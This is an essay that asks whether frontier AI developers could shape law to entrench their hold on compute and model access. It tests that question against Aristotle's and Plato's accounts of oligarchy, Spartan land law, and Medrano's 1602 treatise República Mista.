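# Can the holders of a scarce resource write laws that keep it theirs? Aristotle, Medrano and the developers of frontier AI

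## What the claim says and who holds frontier AI today

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle defined oligarchy as rule by the rich in their own interest. The rich are usually few, but the regime is an oligarchy because its rulers are rich. The classical claim adds that rich rulers shape the law to suit themselves, the law brings them more wealth, and the wealth brings them more power over the law. Tomás Fernández de Medrano, a jurist and royal counsellor, restated the classical idea of oligarchy in *República Mista*, a political treatise published in Madrid in 1602.

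The same suspicion now attaches to the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies are few, their work costs billions of dollars, and some of their leaders have asked governments for regulation. Whether such regulation could work like the self-serving laws of the classical account is mostly a question of fact, and answering it takes a version of the claim that a particular case could fail. Four conditions will do:

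1. A few hold what others need.
2. They shape the law.
3. The law makes the resource harder for others to get or use.
4. The gain buys them more say over the law.

A case can meet only some of these. Suppose a guild wins a monopoly and spends the profits on its members' own enjoyment. Its legal privilege may be very lucrative, but it has no growing hold on the legislature, and the next parliament can repeal its charter. The classical worry is about a guild that spends the profits on influencing parliament. That guild is moving toward entrenchment, which means making a present advantage hard for others to undo, in this case through law.

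### Barriers, capture and side effects

A barrier to entry is a cost or prohibition that keeps newcomers out of a market, and it need not come from the state. Nvidia, the American firm that designs most AI chips, built a software system called CUDA around its hardware. *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, describes CUDA as in essence the industry standard. A rival with an equally fast chip would still have to persuade programmers to leave CUDA, though no statute obliges them to stay. One rough test is to imagine repealing the law in question. If newcomers would be no better off, the incumbent won its advantage in the market. Many real advantages come partly from law and partly from the market.

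Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. An industry can achieve this by winning new rules or by blocking them. Capture need not involve bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes regulation gradually coming to reflect what concentrated industry groups prefer, because those groups have more money than the diffuse public and care more about any single rule. Citing an article by Thomas Metcalf, it adds that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, firms know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold much of what matters. These are good reasons to look for capture, but they don't show that it has happened. The same work also quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's much wider definition, which covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention. That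 definition would include a lobbying campaign that improved the law, so the narrower one is more useful.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that capture need not be corrupt, but complicates the classical picture by observing that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones to keep rivals out. A firm might oppose a law, lose, and then profit because its smaller rivals cope with the law worse. Access would then be harder even though the firm hadn't shaped the law. Intent and effect therefore need separate evidence: for intent, who asked for a rule and what they expected from it; for effect, what happened to newcomers afterwards. Groups other than AI companies could also capture AI law. Education, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies all have lobbyists, and the *Framework*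 lists them among the established groups whose interests AI threatens.

### From chips to answers

Frontier AI depends on chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Nvidia designs chips and pays other firms to manufacture them, and the OECD puts its share of the market for AI GPUs at over 80%. TSMC in Taiwan had about 90% of contracts to manufacture the most advanced chips in 2024, and its leadership said that year that 99% of the world's AI accelerators relied on its technology. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. No other firm has managed to sell an alternative. A small group of firms also makes fast memory, and the Korean firm SK Hynix holds over half the market for the type that AI chips use.

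The finished chips go into data centres, buildings that supply thousands of them with power, cooling and fast connections. "Compute" refers to these chips and data centres, and also to the amount of calculation they perform. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own the largest fleets and are called hyperscalers. All except Meta rent out capacity to other firms as a cloud service.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, measures compute in "H100-equivalents". The unit compares a chip's peak rate of calculation with that of Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*). By this measure, Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or some 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners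 Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. The estimates draw on sales, company disclosures and analysts' reports, and a chip's peak rate is only a rough guide to its usefulness, but errors of several percentage points would not change the overall picture much.

The developer then trains the model by feeding enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, which computers alter repeatedly until the network's outputs improve. The final numbers, called the model's weights, can be stored in a file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, so most leading developers keep the file to themselves and sell access. Customers send requests over the internet to the model, which runs in a data centre, and pay according to the amount of text. Some developers publish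 their weights instead. By the measure in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026.

The companies that train the leading models are not, for the most part, the companies that own the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-equipped developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers:

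| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Where the compute comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company, Meta |
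| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were in operation worldwide at that date, and concludes that the five probably used less than half. The rest ran advertising systems, smaller developers' models, scientific software and much else. The share used by the five could rise quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and grew a third faster than the world total each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, which assumes that chipmakers and lenders keep up.

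### Who can pay

The sums involved are far larger than a start-up normally raises. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected four companies' own guidance on capital spending for 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, for a total of $720–740 billion. Not all of that goes to AI. The spending has strained even these firms, whose combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months fell by 70% from a year earlier, to $62 billion. Yet Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand for compute still exceeded supply.

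Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an example of what it costs to enter the market by renting computing power. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found at least $475 billion of commitments to buy cloud computing in the company's stock-market prospectus, much of it payable whether or not Anthropic has the customers to use it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion of revenue and spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Some of its suppliers are also its owners. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, names Amazon and Google as both its largest equity investors and its largest revenue counterparties. Google also competes with Anthropic, as does SpaceXAI, which rents it an entire data centre.

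Control of such a company also doesn't depend only on financial stakes. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders receives 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, through a share that carries no right to profits. Aristotle's rich ruled because they were rich, whereas this share can give a few people power over something very valuable without making them rich, though they may be rich for other reasons.

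A few firms plainly hold the advanced chips and large data centres that others need. This is less clear for models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and finds that a firm offering the best quality for a given price usually keeps that position for only a few months. It still calls the market highly oligopolistic and expects the risks from concentrated inputs to grow. Firms at different stages of the supply chain also have different interests. A chip designer gains when many developers compete for its chips, whereas a developer would rather have fewer rivals bidding for them. Anyone who says "the AI industry" writes laws for itself therefore has to specify which part of it, because a rule that suits Anthropic could cost Nvidia a good deal of money.

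All of this concentration could exist without any law favouring it. Huge fixed costs, long experience and early bets explain much of it, so a high market share does not by itself establish the classical claim.

### The means to build and the permission to use

Two things are scarce in frontier AI, and people arguing about regulation often confuse them. One is the means to build a frontier model: chips, electricity, skilled people, and the money to pay for them. The other is permission to use a model that already exists. A hospital or a bank wants to send requests to a frontier model rather than train one, and it can send them only if the developer agrees to serve it and the government does not forbid the sale.

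Shortages of compute arise whether or not anyone wants them, but developers can also choose to refuse access to their models. Once a developer has trained a model, serving another customer takes only a little more computing capacity, so a developer that limits its best model to chosen partners creates a scarcity that the hardware alone would not. It may have good reasons, such as a fear that criminals would use the model to break into computers. Either way, the restriction affects competition. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large incumbents in cloud services, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance.

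Law can affect either kind of scarcity. Restrictions on chip sales limit the means to build. Under pre-release approval, a developer may not release a model until a public authority allows it, so a newcomer could raise the money, rent the chips, train the model, and still be unable to sell it.

### A fixed cost, with invented numbers

Even a rule that forbids nothing can burden small firms more than large ones. Suppose a law required every AI developer to write safety reports, hire auditors and keep a compliance staff, at a cost of $20 million a year whatever the developer's size. These figures are invented, but under such a law a firm with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a firm with $40 million would spend half. This difference can arise without anyone intending it, but investors will notice it.

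If the law applies only to firms with annual revenue above $500 million, the large firm still pays 0.1% of its revenue, but the small one pays nothing until it is more than twelve times its present size, when the bill would be 4% of revenue. The law then burdens the incumbent rather than the entrant. Anyone judging whether an AI law protects the leading developers therefore needs to check its threshold before its list of duties.

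Revenue is an imperfect measure of what young AI companies can afford, because they live largely on investors' money. An entrant that has raised $2 billion can afford a $20 million compliance bill. That bill is about a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on computing for research in the first half of 2026, which ran at an annual rate of over $19 billion. For a firm trying to match that spending, the barrier is chips rather than compliance. A fixed compliance cost mainly hurts developers who train or adapt cheaper models and have no hyperscaler backing them.

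The unit used for the threshold also matters. If the legislature sets it in training compute instead of revenue, a company with $40 million in sales falls under the law as soon as it uses its investors' money for one very large training run, and the $20 million is again half its revenue.

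## Aristotle and Plato on land, law and rule by the rich

In *Politics* III.7, Aristotle classifies governments by how many people rule and whose benefit they seek. One person who rules for the common good is a king, and one who rules for himself is a tyrant. A few who rule for the common good form an aristocracy, and a few who rule for the wealthy form an oligarchy. Rule by the many is a polity, or constitutional government, when it serves the common good, and a democracy when it serves only the needy. Aristotle uses the word "democracy" more negatively than most people do now.

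This scheme is based on the number of rulers, but in III.8 Aristotle makes wealth the test of an oligarchy. In IV.4 he supports this by imagining a city of 1,300 in which 1,000 rich men shut 300 free but poor men out of government. He thinks nobody would call this a democracy, although the majority rules. He isn't perfectly consistent, because he ends the same discussion by describing oligarchs as rich, noble and few. Still, *El problema de la oligarquía en la Política de Aristóteles* (Rus Rufino and Arenas-Dolz, 2018) defends the reading by wealth and argues that the modern definition, "rule by the few", follows the word's etymology and omits important parts of Aristotle's thought.

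In III.9, Aristotle rejects the oligarchs' argument that their wealth entitles them to more power. He concedes that they would be right if citizens had formed the city as a business partnership, since a man who put one mina of silver into a fund of a hundred shouldn't draw as much from it as the man who put in the other 99. But people form cities in order to live well, so those who contribute most to a good common life have the better claim, whether or not they are rich. On this view, the oligarchs are wrong even before they take anything from anyone, because they assume that being superior in wealth makes them superior in everything.

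### How estates and offices concentrate

Aristotle describes four grades of oligarchy twice. In IV.5 he sorts them mainly by their rules for filling offices, and in IV.6 he explains how each arises from a distribution of property.

| Grade | Property | Who holds office | Place of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Many owners with moderate estates | Anyone who acquires the required amount | The law governs |
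| Second | Fewer owners with larger estates | People whom the rulers select | The rulers fit the law to their wishes |
| Third | Still fewer owners, still larger estates | The rulers, and then their sons | The law secures the succession |
| Fourth | Great wealth and many friends | The same powerful families | Individuals rule instead of the law |

In the first grade of oligarchy, the owners are numerous and none is rich enough to neglect his own business, so they have no time to rule in person and let the law govern. As estates grow and owners become fewer, they claim more power and decide who may join them. But they are still too weak to rule without law, so, in Benjamin Jowett's translation, "they make the law represent their wishes". This is the closest Aristotle comes in these chapters to claiming that the rich write laws for themselves.

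Aristotle's oligarchs use law while they are strong but not yet strong enough to rule without it. In the fourth grade of oligarchy, they no longer need it. On this account, a rich class that makes laws still depends on other people's willingness to obey them.

IV.6 also describes only half of a loop. Larger estates give their owners a firmer hold on office, which they use to make laws about office. Aristotle says in this chapter that the estates grow, but not that these laws enlarged them. Of the four conditions, the passage clearly meets the second, that the few shape the law, but doesn't support the third, that the law puts the resource further out of others' reach. Elsewhere Aristotle does say how office might enrich its holders. In III.6 he complains that men now want to hold office continually for the sake of the public revenues, and in book V of the *Politics* he returns to the danger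 of magistrates who make money. Money from the treasury would complete the loop, but an official who steals taxes grows richer without making land any harder for others to buy.

Rus Rufino and Arenas-Dolz observe that Aristotle sets out the four grades without concrete examples, in order from the mildest to the most extreme. He names no city that passed through all four, and the grades should not be read as a history. In a commentary of 1588, the Oxford philosopher John Case regrouped them. He combined the first three as a "mixed" oligarchy, in which the rich and the laws both rule, and left the fourth as a "simple" one, in which only the passions of a few men count. Case's division seems more useful for anyone interested in law, since the classical claim can only hold in a mixed oligarchy.

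### Fines that keep the poor at home

The laws Aristotle describes in most detail are the five devices in IV.13 that oligarchies use to deceive the people. They concern the assembly, public offices, the courts, weapons and athletic training. Oligarchies let everyone attend the assembly but fine only the rich for staying away, or fine them much more heavily than the poor. A poor man who would lose a day's earnings by attending therefore stays at work.

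Suppose a city has 200 rich citizens and 800 poor ones (invented figures). If the fine brings out nine in ten of the rich, and one in ten of the poor come anyway, the assembly will have 180 rich men and 80 poor ones, even though it is open to all.

Oligarchic lawmakers treat jury service in the same way. A man with enough property may not decline an office on oath, though a poor man may. The rich pay a fine if they own no weapons or miss their training, and the poor do not, so the rich are armed and fit. Some cities instead let any citizen register for the assembly and the courts, but heavily fine those who register and then fail to appear. People who can't be sure of having the time therefore don't register, and lose the right to sit.

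Most of these laws burden the rich on paper, since the rich pay the fines, but benefit them in practice. Aristotle says democracies do the opposite, paying the poor to attend and not punishing the rich for absence. He would combine the two, paying the poor and fining the rich, so that everybody takes part.

It is unclear how well the oligarchic versions worked. In V.8 Aristotle warns rulers not to rely on devices for deceiving the people, because experience has proved them useless. He may mean only that they don't keep a regime safe in the long run, and they could still have tilted many votes in the meantime. In any case, these laws distribute votes and offices rather than land, so a poor man whom the fines kept out of the assembly could still buy a field under them.

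### Sparta

Aristotle comes closest to describing a complete loop in II.9, where he criticises Sparta. Spartan land had passed into a few hands, and he blames the laws for it. But he doesn't classify Sparta as a plain oligarchy. Any citizen could become an ephor, one of the powerful magistrates who supervised even the kings, and Aristotle thinks this office pulled the constitution toward democracy.

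Sparta's lawgiver made it shameful to buy or sell an estate but allowed anyone to give one away or leave it by will. Aristotle thinks that gifts and bequests lead to the same result as sales. For example, a debtor who couldn't decently sell his farm could still give it to his creditor. Land also moved through marriage, because dowries were large, heiresses were common, and a man could give his heiress in marriage to anyone, including someone already rich. Women held nearly two-fifths of the land. The city also excused fathers of three sons from military service and fathers of four from all public burdens. Families that took up the offer had to divide the same land among more sons.

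The common mess turned poverty into political exclusion. Every citizen had to attend these shared meals and contribute to them, and a man who couldn't contribute lost his rights as a citizen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the contribution is 20 measures of barley a year and a farm produces 60 beyond what the household eats. If the owner's two sons divide the farm, each gets 30 measures and can contribute. If each son then divides his half between two sons of his own, the four grandsons get 15 each and all lose their citizen rights, although the land still yields enough for three contributions. If their plots then pass to a rich neighbour by gift or marriage, he still owes only one contribution, but he has a larger share of the land and there are fewer citizens.

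Aristotle reports that, as a result, a country that could support 1,500 cavalry and 30,000 heavy infantry had fewer than 1,000 citizens, though by tradition it had once had 10,000. The rich had kept the land, but a single defeat, by which he means the battle of Leuctra in 371 BC, broke the power of the city that protected it.

Crete, which Aristotle describes in II.10, also had common meals, but it paid for them out of public produce and the tribute of a subject population, so poor citizens could eat and keep their rights. The damage in Sparta therefore came from how the city funded its meals.

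Sparta meets the first condition. It also meets the third, because its laws let land accumulate and took rights away from people who had too little of it. Wealth also bought influence. Aristotle says that poor men often became ephors and took bribes, and that members of the council of elders took bribes too. It is harder to show that Sparta meets the second condition, because Aristotle blames a lawgiver's mistake and nowhere says that rich Spartans wrote the inheritance law or asked for it.

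Plutarch, writing more than four centuries later, tells a story that would fill the gap. In his *Life of Agis*, an ephor called Epitadeus quarrels with his son and carries a law that lets a man give or leave his estate to anyone, and the powerful men of Sparta eagerly take advantage of it. Schütrumpf (1987), in *The Rhetra of Epitadeus*, calls this law a Platonist's fiction (a *rhetra* is a Spartan enactment). If he is right, the story can't independently support the theory of greedy lawmakers, because somebody who already held the theory made it up. The historian Stephen Hodkinson also rejects the idea that Sparta once had a system of equal lots for such a law to break. On his account, land was always private, daughters inherited as well as sons, and wealthy families kept estates together by marrying one another. Ordinary inheritance and the fixed mess contribution would then have concentrated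 the land without any new law.

### Land taken against the law at Thurii

Thurii was a Greek colony in southern Italy. In V.7 Aristotle says that its notables, or upper class, acquired all the land "contrary to law", which they could do because the government leaned toward oligarchy. But the common people, trained by war, overcame the oligarchs' guards, and those who had too much land gave it up. The city also lowered its property qualification for office and increased the number of magistrates.

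The case of Thurii is evidence against the view that oligarchs work mainly through legislation. The notables there got the land even though a law already forbade it. They needed officials who would not enforce that law, and a government that leaned toward them provided such officials. Earlier, in IV.5, Aristotle remarks that a constitution can be democratic in its laws while the people in charge run it in an oligarchic spirit. He adds that after a revolution the old laws often stay in force while the winners encroach a little at a time.

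Thurii meets the second condition only if "shaping the law" includes controlling enforcement as well as passing statutes. Even then, it does not literally meet the third, because the written law favoured wider ownership. The failure to apply that law closed off the land, so reading the statutes alone would not reveal the problem.

Aristotle attributes the loss of the land to the people's experience of war. He doesn't say that the notables lost it because they held it illegally, or that a proper statute would have protected them. People who could beat armed guards might have overridden a statute too.

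Aristotle tells another story about Thurii in the same chapter, and in this one legislation matters a great deal. The law made generals wait five years before holding the post again. Some young officers who were popular with the soldiers wanted to repeal it so that they could command without a break. The councillors resisted at first, then agreed because they thought the rest of the constitution would be left alone. They could not stop the further changes that followed, and a few families ended up controlling the state. The officers entrenched themselves by removing a rule. They started with the support of the soldiers, and Aristotle doesn't say whether they were rich.

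### The laws that Plato's rulers refuse to pass

Plato wrote the *Republic* about a generation before Aristotle's *Politics*. Its main speaker, Socrates, explains how a city ruled by honour-loving soldiers decays into an oligarchy and then into a democracy. The account is a philosophical reconstruction, and Socrates doesn't claim to describe any particular city. The discussion of oligarchy runs from 550c to 557a, in the page numbers of the Renaissance edition that scholars cite.

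The decay begins when the soldiers hoard gold in private houses. They find ways to spend it and bend the laws to allow this. As they come to admire wealth, they admire virtue less. Eventually, by force or intimidation, they pass a law that bars anyone below a fixed amount of property from office (551b). Socrates compares this to choosing a ship's pilot by his wealth and refusing the helm to a better sailor who is poor.

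Up to this point Plato's oligarchs legislate, much like Aristotle's, but at 555c they choose not to. They hold office because they are rich, and they see young men from good families wasting their inheritances. They could restrain these young men by law but don't, because they mean to lend to them, buy up their property, and become richer and more respected still. Rus Rufino and Arenas-Dolz summarise the passage as describing rulers who put all their effort into increasing and keeping their wealth. Socrates names two laws that would help, at 556a and 556b. One would stop people from disposing of their property however they please. The other would make most voluntary contracts at the lender's own risk, so that a man who lent to a spendthrift could not count on the courts to get his money back.

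Together with the property qualification, this makes a tighter feedback loop than anything in *Politics* IV.6. A young man borrows against his farm, spends the money and can't repay, so the lender takes the farm. The borrower now falls below the qualification, so the transaction makes a ruler richer and removes somebody who might have voted against him. The borrower stays in the city, in debt and without rights, and Socrates thinks that men like him will sooner or later revolt.

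Plato's rulers decline to make a law, but they still depend on courts that enforce sales and debts, and refusing to reform an existing rule is a way of keeping it. Something similar happened in Athens in the early sixth century BC, though the lenders took people as well as land. As Rus Rufino and Arenas-Dolz recount, the rich were reducing farmers to slavery over unpaid debts, and the Athenians chose Solon to reform the constitution and curb the power of the rich. Solon cancelled debts and banned loans secured on the borrower's person. The episode supports Plato's mechanism, but it also shows that a change in the law could break it.

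In *Politics* V.12, Aristotle objects to Plato's account. He argues that oligarchies arise because people with far more property think it unjust for those with none to have an equal share in the city, not merely because officials love money. He adds that many oligarchies forbid rulers to engage in business. He also denies that ruined spendthrifts are the general cause of revolution, since leading men stir up trouble when they lose their fortunes, but nothing very terrible follows when other people lose theirs. These are good objections to Plato's story as a universal sequence, but they don't refute the narrower point that rulers can profit by declining to pass a law.

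### Monopolies without legislation

Aristotle also knew that a person without political power could corner a market. In I.11 he tells how people mocked the philosopher Thales of Miletus for being poor. Thales foresaw from the stars a large olive harvest, and while it was still winter he put down small deposits on all the olive presses in Miletus and Chios. He got them at a low price because nobody bid against him. When the harvest came and everyone needed a press at once, he rented them out on his own terms.

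In the other story in that chapter, a man in Sicily used money that others had deposited with him to buy all the iron from the ironworks. When the merchants arrived, he was the only seller, and he made a hundred talents on the fifty he had spent. Dionysius, the ruler of Syracuse, let him keep the money but ordered him to leave the city, on the ground that his way of making profits harmed the ruler's interests.

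Both men controlled something others needed, and neither had influenced a law to get it. Thales's advantage lasted for one harvest. The Sicilian's monopoly was very profitable, but he had so little influence over the government that the ruler expelled him. Aristotle adds that cities short of money sometimes create monopolies too, so lawmakers could also use the method, but in these cases they used it to raise public revenue.

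### Remedies

Several of Aristotle's remedies deal with land. He notes in II.7 that Solon and others limited how much land one person could acquire, and that at Locri a man could sell his property only if he proved he had suffered some misfortune. In V.8 he recommends that estates pass by inheritance and never by gift, and that nobody receive more than one inheritance, which is almost exactly the opposite of the Spartan rule.

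But restrictions on land could also support an oligarchic constitution. A law on the island of Leucas preserved the original lots. Aristotle says that when the Leucadians abolished it, their constitution became too democratic, because men without the old qualification could now hold office. A ban on selling land keeps the rich from buying out the poor, but where office depends on owning a lot, it also protects those who already own lots.

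Aristotle also doubts that redistribution would be enough. Phaleas of Chalcedon had proposed that all citizens own equal amounts of land. Aristotle replies that lawgivers would do better to moderate people's desires, since the worst crimes come from wanting too much, and nobody becomes a tyrant to escape the cold. He adds that the upper class would resent equality.

Aristotle's most insistent advice in V.8 is that magistrates should be unable to make money from their posts. He thinks the common people don't greatly mind being left out of office, and may be glad of the time for their own affairs, but get angry when they suspect their rulers of stealing. If office brings no profit, the poor will prefer to work, and the rich, who don't need the money, will serve. To prevent theft, outgoing officials should hand over the public funds in front of the whole assembly and deposit copies of the accounts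 with the city's brotherhoods, companies and tribes. These measures leave the rich in office but try to stop them from using it to get richer.

This works best when the rich hold the offices themselves. A wealthy man who influences magistrates from outside has no public accounts to hand over. The political theorist Gordon Arlen, drawing on Aristotle, defines oligarchs as people who use concentrated personal wealth to exert harmful discretionary influence. They can do this even in a democracy whose officials are honest and modestly paid. Aristotle says less about that case, though he suggests that the law should guard against anyone whose friends or money give him too much power, and that such a man should leave the country.

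The remedy Aristotle values most is a large middle class. He argues in IV.11 that the very rich never learn to obey and the very poor never learn to command, so a city of only these two groups becomes one of masters and slaves. People of moderate property don't covet their neighbours' goods or attract envy, and both rich and poor can accept them as arbiters. He also favours constitutions that combine rich and poor, an idea that survives in the "mixed republic" of Medrano's title. But the remedy suits cities that are already fairly healthy, and he concedes that a government of the middle has rarely, if ever, existed. In most cities the middle class was small, and whichever side won a struggle treated control of the state as its prize.

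In *Politics* II.11, Aristotle says that Carthage's oligarchic government kept the peace by sending one group of citizens after another to its colonies, where they grew rich. He regards this as luck, and says that if some misfortune struck and the subjects rebelled, the law would offer no way of restoring order.

### How oligarchies fall

Aristotle thinks oligarchies are less safe than democracies. In V.1 he says that the people of a democracy have only the oligarchs to fear, whereas oligarchs may fall out with the people and also with one another. If the rich could always use their wealth to secure laws that protect it, oligarchies should instead become steadily safer.

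Many of the cases Aristotle collects in V.6 are quarrels among the rich. At Massalia, Istros and Heraclea the ruling group was so narrow that it excluded wealthy men, who made trouble until they got in. Heraclea widened its oligarchy to 600 members, and Istros ended as a democracy. Some cities barred a father and son, or two brothers, from holding office together, so even leading families had members with a grievance. At Elis ninety senators governed for life, drawn from certain families, and very few others entered the senate. Each step that concentrates office shuts out people with money and education, who then want to undo it. At Cnidos the upper class split over this kind of exclusion, and the common people chose a leader from among the notables and defeated the rest.

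Other oligarchs ruined themselves. Some wasted their fortunes and then turned to revolution or robbed the treasury. Others couldn't trust the people, so they hired mercenaries, whose general sometimes made himself tyrant, as Timophanes did at Corinth.

Growth could also undo an oligarchy without anyone intending it. Suppose a city admits to office anyone with property above a certain value, set so that only a few qualify. After a long peace the same property may be worth many times as much, and almost everyone qualifies. To prevent this, Aristotle advises cities in V.8 to compare the total value of property with that of past years, annually or every third or fifth year, and to raise or lower the qualification by law to match.

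Rus Rufino and Arenas-Dolz note that Aristotle ranks oligarchy with tyranny as the shortest-lived of regimes, but they conclude that oligarchy has been the most frequent form of government in history and a lasting one. Both can be right if particular oligarchies fall and new ones replace them. That would be bad for supporters of democracy, but it would not be entrenchment, because the losers would still be able to remove the people in power.

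Some oligarchies did last. A small group ruled the large city of Pharsalus in Thessaly, and Aristotle says the city was stable because its rulers were on good terms with one another. He says in V.8 that durable oligarchies also treat outsiders decently and bring the most able of them into the government. Matthew Simonton, a historian of classical Greek oligarchy, puts more emphasis on institutions, arguing that oligarchs survived by using rules and procedures to keep one another in line and prevent ordinary citizens from acting together. On that view, much of an oligarchy's lawmaking restrained the oligarchs themselves, since a single ambitious member who appealed to the people could bring down the rest.

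## Medrano's account of oligarchy in 1602

Tomás Fernández de Medrano took most of his classification of governments from Aristotle, but he wrote for a monarchy and had spent his career serving princes. He came from Entrena in La Rioja, northern Spain. He was secretary to Giovanni Andrea Doria, a Genoese prince, for two years, then worked in Rome under the count of Olivares for eight years. From 1591 to 1598 he was secretary of state and war to the duke of Savoy, a son-in-law of Philip II of Spain.

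In the opening story of *República Mista*, King Ptolemy of Egypt asks the ambassadors of seven republics for the three precepts that govern each one. The Athenian, for example, answers that his city does not let the rich be partial, the poor be idle or the rulers be ignorant. Medrano says he wrote seven treatises, one for each republic. Only the one on Rome reached print, and its precepts are religion, obedience and justice. He sets out the forms of government in the prologue.

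### A father's book under his son's name

The 1602 edition of Tomás Fernández de Medrano's *Republica mista* has 158 pages. Its title page shows the arms of the Duke of Lerma, the favourite of King Philip III, and names Tomás's son Juan as the author. But in the licence to print it, dated September 1601, the king says that Juan found the work among his father's papers. The scholar Miguel Herrero García concluded that Tomás wrote it. The book contains first-person accounts of events in Italy and a speech by the duke of Savoy, whom Tomás had served.

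Tomás's reasons for hiding are less clear. He compares himself to a masked jouster who has come out of a prison, fears he will win no honour, and asks not to be made to reveal himself. The prison may be real or part of the metaphor. The arrangement also let Juan sign the dedication to Lerma, in which he calls himself the child of grateful servants and asks for the duke's continued favour.

The licence gave Juan a small legal monopoly. For six years nobody else could print or sell the book in Castile without his permission. Anyone who did would forfeit the copies and the type and pay a fine of 50,000 maravedís, split equally among the accuser, the treasury and the judge. In return, the royal council set the book's price. The king also ordered his courts to observe the decree and its contents. This order is best read as enforcing the printing privilege, and it did not make Medrano's political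 doctrine law.

### What makes a few rulers an oligarchy

Medrano pairs three good governments with three corrupt ones: monarchy with tyranny, aristocracy with oligarchy, and timocracy with democracy. He uses "timocracy" to mean rule by people of moderate wealth, Aristotle's middle class. Plato had used the word for rule by honour-loving soldiers.

Medrano defines aristocracy as rule by a few men with a reputation for good customs and learning, who make laws for everyone else solely for the public benefit. In an oligarchy, a few "noble or wealthy men" seize control of public administration, disregard the poor and pursue private benefit. He gives Sicily and "all ancient oligarchies" as examples but doesn't describe any of them.

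In Medrano's account, the few also make the laws in an aristocracy, the good form of their rule, and he mentions lawmaking only in that definition. An oligarchy is corrupt because of whom its rulers mean to benefit. Aristotle draws the same distinction, though Medrano's "private benefit" is broader than the wealth that Aristotle's oligarchs pursue, as Rus Rufino and Arenas-Dolz read him. Medrano also allows noblemen to count as oligarchs whether or not they are rich, so his definition is looser than Aristotle's on the role of wealth, the point Aristotle took most trouble over.

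A definition based on purpose is hard to apply because the same law can serve different purposes. Suppose that in each of two cities a council of twelve respected men bans imported flour. The first council believes that the flour carries disease, while the members of the second own the mills. Bread becomes equally expensive in both cities, but only the second council is behaving like an oligarchy.

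Medrano also does not describe a loop between law and wealth. He comes closest to giving a cause when he repeats Aristotle's claim that extremes of wealth and poverty tend to produce extreme democracy, intolerable oligarchy or tyranny. That explains how inequality can lead to an oligarchy, but not how an oligarchy's laws increase inequality.

Medrano's definitions are more specific about abuse by the poor. In the worst of his five kinds of democracy, the multitude rules in place of the law and oppresses "the virtuous, the wealthy, and the noble" with daily, self-serving decrees.

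Medrano's favourite aristocracy is Sparta, which he says lasted for nearly five hundred years. His Spartan ambassador boasts that the city has no envy, because its citizens are equal, and no greed, because they hold their goods in common. Aristotle describes a Sparta where a few people owned the land and poor men lost their citizenship. Medrano used the city as a model, although Aristotle's version would have been a good example of the danger he was defining.

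### A mixed republic with one sovereign

Medrano proposes combining the three good forms of government. He argues that any simple form soon slides into the vice nearest to it unless the others moderate it. Aristocracy becomes oligarchy unless it has a king above it and people of moderate means beside it. He cites Sparta, Carthage and Rome as republics that many writers considered mixed in this way.

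The French jurist Jean Bodin had argued in 1576 that no such mixture was possible. Carrasco Martínez (2001–2002) quotes the core of his argument in *Cultura política e identidad aristocráticas en la Europa de los reyes y los privados*. Bodin held that the main mark of sovereignty is the power to give law to subjects. If the subjects could also make law, nobody would have to obey, and a prince can't give law to people from whom he has to receive it. Bodin concluded that sovereignty cannot be divided among a prince, the lords and the people.

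Medrano avoids the difficulty by hardly dividing sovereignty. In the same passage that recommends mixture, he classifies Spain as a monarchy because a single prince holds authority there, and Venice as an aristocracy because its nobles hold power. He lists eight powers of a sovereign, among them making and repealing laws, appointing and removing high officials, and levying taxes. Councils and magistrates may use these powers on the king's behalf, but the powers remain his. This answers Bodin but weakens the remedy, because a council that acts only by the king's permission can't do much to moderate him.

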